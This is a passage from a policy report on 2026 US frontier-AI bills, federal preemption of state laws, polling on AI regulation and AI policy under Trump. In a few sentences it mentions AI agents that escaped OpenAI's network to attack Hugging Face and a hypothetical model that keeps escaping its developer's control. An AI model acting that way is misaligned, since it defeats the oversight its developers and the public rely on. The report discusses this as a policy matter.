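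Gottheimer and Lawler's bill avoids the question of testing models before release and instead sets standards for organisations that use AI agents. NIST would write the standards, which would cover keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the standards when they buy and deploy agents, and other organisations could choose to. Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products, support the bill and would probably gain customers from it.

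The two sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face, but their standards would have only partly helped. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have caught the agents before they got out, but an inventory of Hugging Face's own agents would not have included intruders from another company's network. The bill requires so little of AI developers that it is the easiest of the five for supporters of fast AI development to accept.

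### The Senate talks

Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, who had much more influence over the Senate's schedule, were meanwhile writing their own bill with Amy Klobuchar. It was a revision of one that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023, according to WLRN. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been waiting in Cruz's committee for a year.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Reuters described the bill's terms, based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report. The senators had not published a text, so the terms are less certain than those of the House bills.

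Under the pact senators were discussing, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care usually matters because someone can sue over a breach. If the commerce secretary alone could enforce this one, it would work more like ordinary regulation, and people who want companies to be liable would gain little from it.

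Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. The proposal was still striking because the talks included Cruz, who had tried a year earlier to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

In Stan's account, negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Companies were still working with the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI voluntarily. A mandatory role would give the testers information that a company might prefer to hide. It would also give an administration more leverage over a company it disliked, a danger that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department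 had illustrated.

President Trump made a deal harder to reach on 14 September. In the post in which he called AI takeover a hoax, he wrote that "Destructive Forces" would not stop AI during his term. He did not threaten to veto the senators' draft specifically, but Republican senators now had to consider whether to vote for a bill he might attack weeks before an election. House Speaker Mike Johnson had also signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

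On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He had already cancelled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

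Cruz's explanation suggests that the talks stalled over the bill's terms and not only because of Trump. Trump's opposition may still have made both sides less willing to compromise, since Republicans would have angered him and Democrats would have given up state laws for a bill he might never sign.

### One unsafe model under two proposals

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model in March. On 1 March its verifier finds that the model gives detailed help with making a deadly virus, that public sources don't offer the same help, and that users can easily get around the safeguards.

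Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. Once the order took effect, the company would have 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after 45 days, which leaves at least five days after the decision to issue a final one.

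A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The secretary would have to lift the order if the company repaired the safeguards well enough to remove the danger. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

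Apart from constitutional claims, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it. It could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where the judge would rule only on whether the secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably.

All of this depends on the secretary wanting to act. If the secretary ignored the verifier's warning, the company could release the model on schedule. No other federal official could step in, because the sponsors make these orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause protects companies from improvised presidential orders, though it would not have protected Anthropic from the Defense Department, which gave a different reason for designating the company. In an administration that considers the danger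 a hoax, the clause would leave the decision to a reluctant commerce secretary.

The reported Senate draft would let the government act without waiting for a private verifier. The secretary could ask the company to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions against helping someone make the virus. The company would struggle to do so, and the government could block the release. The company could then sue.

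The senators had not made public whether the block would stay in force during a court case. If it did, and the judge took four months, a company with a good defence would still lose four months of sales. But without the block, the company could publish the weights in the first week and make the judge's decision pointless. Obernolte and Trahan chose to keep an order in force unless a court suspends it, which is the safer rule when nobody can undo a release.

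The proposals might differ more over a model that has no virus expertise but keeps escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers such a model if its escape could cause enough harm. Cruz said the Senate talks concerned catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so a bill limited to those risks might not cover such a model.

### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act's main attraction for companies may be its preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause is aimed at. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said in announcing the bill that it would create one national standard and "prevent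 a patchwork of state regulations".

This clause is much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. Obernolte and Trahan also offer federal duties in exchange, which Marsha Blackburn had made a condition of accepting preemption. States would lose the power to write these rules themselves, but state attorneys general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

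The proposal would block some state requirements without imposing federal ones in their place. A company that has trained a frontier model but spent only $600 million on AI over three years would not need an annual audit under federal law, and no state could require one. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models would fall outside the federal rules. A court might then have to decide whether states could regulate them, because the preemption clause refers to developers of any AI model while the definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models.

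The preemption clause also sets no starting date of its own, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans, and verifiers would start work even later, after the government had licensed some. In the meantime, the public could have fewer protections than before. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

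Lieu and Moran's bill would leave state AI laws in place, but it would exempt the information companies give the government under it from state open-records laws. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, though it is hard to say which ones without a text. The 20 organisations that wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer on 16 September wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act would fully allow this.

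Preemption could help a bill pass as well as block it. The White House had asked Congress in March to override burdensome state laws, so a president who dislikes federal safety rules might accept some to get rid of state ones. Democrats would want the federal rules to be strong, but stronger rules would make the deal less attractive to the president.

### Where the bills stood in December

None of the five bills had become law by early December 2026, and negotiators still had not agreed on preemption. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July, including Energy and Commerce. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring, which expected Lieu to keep promoting the AI Kill Switch Act too. However, the firm singled out limits on chip exports as the AI measure Congress might advance in the lame-duck session.

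Kennedy told Semafor in September that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too. Sponsors who have to start again in January will face a Democratic House majority that includes Scott Wiener. He wrote several of California's AI laws and may not want Congress to override them.

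## What voters say and how question wording changes it

In a five-day poll of American adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The poll ended on 28 September 2026, the day before Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said their AI bill would wait until after the election.

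AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans gave both goals that rating. Slightly fewer than half of adults gave it to competing with countries such as China, though Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats. President Trump has used competition with China as his main reason for resisting limits on AI, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

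### Caution and competition with China

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, a few days after Trump called AI takeover a hoax. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

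In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. About eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the country, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

The three polls seem to conflict on competition with China because the pollsters asked different questions. One suggests that the public wants to beat China, another that it doesn't much care about doing so, and the third that it would rather be careful. AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately, without having to choose between them. Someone who rated competing with China as only moderately important isn't counted among those who rated it highly, but may still believe that the United States should stay ahead. Fox made people choose, which shows which goal they would put first but not whether they also value the other.

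Voters can also want both slower development and a lead over China. A country with a year's lead can slow down by three months and still be ahead. A voter might want the United States to keep its lead but accept a smaller one in return for better testing. Without changing her mind, she could tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, tell CBS that America must develop it faster than China, and choose caution when Fox makes her pick.

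Many people hold such combinations of views. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with it. Those shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both statements.

Fox's wording probably increased support for the cautious option. Voters chose between protecting the country from risks and keeping it ahead of its rivals, but the question did not mention that caution might let China overtake the United States. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey that did mention this possibility. A majority of voters still preferred stricter AI rules, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

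A Republican-aligned polling group, America's New Majority Project, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies allowing it. The group also tested the argument that limits could make China the world leader in AI. It concluded that the argument can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development remained a minority position. That test is better evidence about the effect of mentioning China than a comparison of polls from different firms. For instance, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted speed despite possible errors. Neither option mentioned China, yet the result is almost the same as Fox's. Mentioning China might make little difference, or the different samples and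 wording might have hidden an effect.

### Who should regulate AI

Fox's polls also show how the form of a question can change the apparent demand for federal action. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Taken alone, that result would suggest that few voters wanted federal oversight.

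In May 2026 Fox News let voters assign responsibility to more than one body, and 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility, compared with 54% for the technology industry and 39% for state governments. Opinion may have shifted in the five months between the polls, when Anthropic released its report on Claude Mythos Preview. But much of the difference must come from the question, because in December voters who wanted both companies and the government to act had to choose one.

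The May poll also found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In Fox's poll, voters under 30 were less likely to think regulation was urgent than those aged 65 and over (69% compared with 84%). But when AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, people under 30 were more likely to say yes than those aged 60 and over (70% compared with 60%). Some young people may dislike the pace of AI without expecting the government to do much about it.

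People can also want regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups where a majority (57%) had confidence in the government to do this. That doesn't necessarily mean they support new rules, because someone who trusts the president may think he needs no new law to deal with AI.

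Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with the issue.

### Polls from advocacy groups

Groups that want AI regulation have commissioned many of the most detailed polls. A sponsor can choose the questions, the answer options and which results to publish, so a large majority in such a poll needs checking against polls from media organisations and universities. The poll may still accurately measure opinion on the questions it asked.

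In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for more cautious AI development, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. A voter who cared only about terrorism would have had good reason to choose it, even with no opinion on the pace of AI. The result suggests that voters of both parties like safeguards when they are presented as protection from enemies. It can't show whether that description increased support, because AIPI's question tied caution to that purpose.

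AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is more informative because its survey of 1,007 voters offered three policies for the most advanced AI in different pairs.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
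| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards. Campaigners for a ban could cite the first figure and their opponents the second. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose a ban over no regulation but not over mandatory standards. These voters support a ban to avoid having no rules, and most of them would presumably be content with standards.

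A vote in Congress on final passage is also a choice between two options, a bill and no bill, so the 78% to 8% result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a frontier AI law. But the phrase "mandatory standards" doesn't specify whether a federal law would override state laws, who would test the models or whether officials could block a release. Senate negotiators failed to settle these questions, and a voter who likes standards in general might oppose either side's answer.

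The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. A pause until AI is safe sounds temporary, and respondents can imagine it lasting as long as they like, which the word "completely" doesn't allow. Some supporters of a pause might be much less keen if they expected proof of safety to take 20 years.

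Questions about extinction can also produce large majorities. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for AIPI about a statement that the Center for AI Safety had published that May, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It called for the world to give preventing extinction from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics or nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% agreed in that poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who saw the same wording in a 2024 survey. Voters can agree with the statement without supporting any law or accepting any trade-off. They can also agree without thinking extinction is likely, just as people want governments to prevent nuclear war without expecting one.

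Independent polls support the direction of the advocates' findings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 65% answered "too little". That is 13 points below AIPI's figure for mandatory standards, which came from a question that compared them with no regulation.

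### A choice experiment in seven countries

Researchers can reduce the problem of loaded alternatives by varying the alternatives at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 through a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature of a proposal matters.

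Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

These features can combine in eight ways. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They picked their preferred proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Before each set of three pairs, they read a short introduction that gave both benefits and risks. For warfare, the benefits included an advantage on the battlefield.

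Suppose a respondent must choose between a national safety rule written by the government and an international innovation rule written by companies. If the respondent picks the first, nobody can tell which feature decided it. But a computer combines the features at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to come from the government or to be international. Over thousands of choices, the effects of the other features cancel out, and any remaining difference in how often respondents choose safety and innovation proposals must come from the proposals' purpose.

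Across all seven countries, respondents picked safety proposals more often than innovation proposals by 12 percentage points. They always chose one of two proposals, so they picked about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates how strongly people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so half of the proposals in those pairs won whatever people thought of safety. If *p* is the share of the remaining 57% of pairs in which the safety proposal won, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, and *p* is about 0.61. Safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 61% to 39% when a pair offered both.

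This is a much smaller majority than Fox's eight in ten, partly because respondents were also weighing two other features and sometimes cared more about those. Some may also have clicked without reading. Lundgren and Tallberg deliberately kept inattentive people in their main analysis, though the results held up without them. Random clicking pushes every result towards 50%, so attentive respondents would probably have shown a stronger preference. Americans' preference for safety was among the three strongest in the seven countries. They also favoured government rules over company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international ones.

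Respondents favoured safety about as strongly for warfare as for the workplace and policing. This matters for the national security framing because one would most expect people to put innovation first when it comes to military AI. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention a race with China, and "people's safety" could mean protection from anything, including a faulty weapon.

They had also expected people on the left to favour government rules more than people on the right did, but found no such difference in any of the three preferences. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and analysed all seven countries together, so the result is only indirect evidence about Democrats and Republicans.

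### How large the party gap is

American polls that report results by party differ on how far apart the parties are, partly because they measure different things.

In a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist, found that majorities of both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which majorities of both parties opposed data centres in their own communities.

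| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer policies that limit rapid AI development | America's New Majority Project | 64% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May to June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, from Pointer | 76% | 54% |
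| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | Talking Points Memo, August 2026 | 76% | 52% |

The parties are closest on general concern about AI and further apart on whether the government has done enough. State legislators and local officials showed the same pattern in earlier surveys. A Republican who worries about AI may approve of what Trump has done about it, or may dislike regulation in general.

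The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans. In random samples of that size, chance could move the 24-point gap between them by about five points in either direction, so the gap is almost certainly real. The Republican majority is less certain. Chance could shift the 53% by about four points, so the true share of Republicans who think the government has done too little might be just under half.

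YouGov and AP-NORC asked almost identical questions about speed and got similar overall totals, 65% and 64%, but the party gap was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's. Trump attacked the calls for a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the firms find respondents differently, and two polls can't establish a trend.

### Whether a security message changes opinion

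Advocates of safeguards hope that calling AI a security risk will win over Republicans who would ignore warnings about extinction. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different reasons for the same law, such as preventing terrorists from building weapons, protecting jobs or preventing human extinction. The researcher would then compare support among Republicans and Democrats in each group. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this for a law on frontier models.

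The closest experiment dates from 2019. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short news articles, including one with a nationalist argument. This design can show how arguments about rivalry affect attitudes to an arms race, but not whether security is a persuasive argument for restricting American companies. The study was also done before ChatGPT, when most people had little reason to have an opinion on AI.

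*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Consistent with this, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill on children and chatbots while broader bills on frontier models waited. But people can agree with a message without wanting to act on it, so the 70% who agreed in 2023 that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority may have been sincere even if they had no wish to call their senator.

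Campaigners may be able to combine several concerns about AI in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these tests, people in focus groups turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) concluded that one story worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The story begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the attack on Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups can help explain why people like a message, but they are too small to show how many voters it would persuade.

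Other experiments confirm that information about AI can change support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) randomly showed Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. Their experiment concentrated on AI's economic effects, and neither study tested a security message.

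Some surveys include security risks without isolating their effect. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland told respondents about AI's benefits and then its dangers, including that "bad actors" might use it to take down energy grids. A briefing like this helps people give more informed answers, but because it also covered many other concerns, nobody can tell how much the warning about energy grids affected the result.

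A proper test would need a large sample. An experiment with 1,000 people might include 330 Republicans, or 110 for each of three messages. Chance alone could then produce a difference of about 13 points between two messages. With 500 Republicans for each message, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points.

The researcher would also have to choose which security threat to describe, because the risk of terrorists using an American model is a reason to restrict it, while the risk of China catching up is a reason not to. Republicans in AP-NORC's poll were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China as highly important, so a vague appeal to national security might persuade some Republicans to oppose safeguards.

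### Support and salience in the 2026 election

Support is the share of people who favour a policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to them, for instance when they decide how to vote. Politicians can safely ignore a policy that 80% of voters favour if hardly any of those voters would change their vote over it.

An exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections seems to show that AI had become highly salient. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that more than half called "AI data centers" a major factor. These two wordings mean different things. If the question was about AI data centers, voters were judging buildings that use a lot of power and water, and may not have been thinking about AI models at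 all. If it was about AI and data centers, it combined two subjects, and nobody can separate the answers.

People have many reasons to dislike data centres that are unrelated to AI safety. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 65% of 1,000 adults opposed having one in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. A broad distrust of AI and the industry came up in 13% of answers. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, but distrust of the industry can also be about jobs or privacy.

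Views on data centres and views on AI are related. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres near them, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to them. The exit poll therefore probably picked up some general unease about AI, but it can't show how much of that unease was about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

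Voters can also call several issues major factors, so that answer doesn't show which issue matters most to them. According to CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Among people voting for Republicans, the economy also came first, but immigration was second.

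Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Talking Points Memo's count. People who opposed data centres also preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25% in its August survey, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. This is still a correlation, and some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

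Congress responded to data centres sooner than to frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill would also change how the federal government issues permits, so some senators may have supported it for that reason. The Senate had not held a recorded floor vote on any of the main frontier model bills, and exit polls did not include a question on whether voters objected to that.

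## What survived the change of president in January 2025

Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models when Joe Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so Donald Trump could undo most of Biden's AI policy without Congress. Biden had justified much of that policy on national security grounds, which Republicans also take seriously. What happened to it under Trump is therefore some evidence of whether a security justification protects a policy when the other party takes over. But the evidence covers only one change of president and six main policies, and all six had some security purpose, so they can't be compared with AI policies that had none.

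| Biden policy | Legal form | What had happened by December 2026 | Reason the Trump administration gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty for AI developers | Executive order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | It was one of several "harmful" orders |
| Permanent reporting rule | Proposed agency rule | It had not taken effect | Unclear |
| National Security Memorandum on AI | Presidential memorandum | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 | "Undue bureaucracy" had slowed the adoption of AI |
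| AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department with no statute of its own | It still existed, under its third name | It should promote innovation as well as security |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | Officials had renegotiated them and added three companies | They should match the AI Action Plan |
| Rule on worldwide chip exports | Agency rule | Officials had stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it | It would burden companies and strain relations with other countries |

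Trump revoked Biden's executive order in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service. This ended the reporting duty along with the parts on discrimination and jobs. Trump could have kept the duty alone, and the Defense Production Act, on which Biden had based it, was still law. It is unclear whether officials ever formally withdrew the Commerce Department's unfinished rule, which would have made the duty permanent.

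The National Security Memorandum lasted 16 months longer than the order. Trump rescinded it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which similarly aims to get security agencies to adopt AI they can trust. He still required the agencies to test AI systems and make sure the systems were reliable and controllable.

The main changes concern the companies that supply the military. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change one without the government's approval. Agencies also had to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violated the new policy. He signed the policy while the Defense Department was in court with Anthropic over the limits the company had placed on Claude.

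Trump also rescinded the old memorandum's "associated guidance", which apparently includes the document that kept humans involved in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new public text has no equivalent requirement. Trump ordered a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI within 90 days, and either might contain one.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in Biden's last days in office, would have extended limits on exports of American AI chips to countries around the world, partly to stop the chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration reversed the policy in May 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

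### The AI Safety Institute under Trump

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also wanted the centre to keep commercial AI secure. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

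The centre has tested models under both presidents. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the testers versions of a model with fewer safeguards, or none, so that the testers can see what the model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

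The centre's funding did not grow with its work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million, because the centre could also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

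The centre also lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked, was part of the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST, the standards agency that is the centre's parent body, was also the centre's acting director.

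In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press later reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such interference when the centre publishes no reports.

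Neither party seems to want to close the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it by statute and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre needed more resources.

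### Government testing returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare, who writes on arms control, describes the order and the June memorandum as a more cautious stance after a period of relative freedom for companies.

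The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order. It sets up testing in three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

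Developers do not have to take part in the tests under Trump's order, and he wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence. The tests cover only cyber abilities, whereas Biden had required developers to report test results on biological weapons and other dangers. The agencies in charge of Trump's tests only have to consult NIST.

Even this order was weaker than an earlier draft. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who had taken the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, objected that companies could still release powerful models under the final order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government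 access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Secrecy makes the programme hard to judge. The White House finalised the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances check the assessments, which would allow independent review without making the tests public.

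The administration took a much stronger step against Anthropic. By early July it had required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Transformer describes the measure as export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and says the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others.

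The Trump administration had rejected licensing, but it still blocked an American model, using a power that Congress designed for exports. Romney's bill would have given the developer a review with a deadline and a right to appeal. Instead, Anthropic had to wait for Trump's advisers to settle their disagreement.

### Chip controls in 2025

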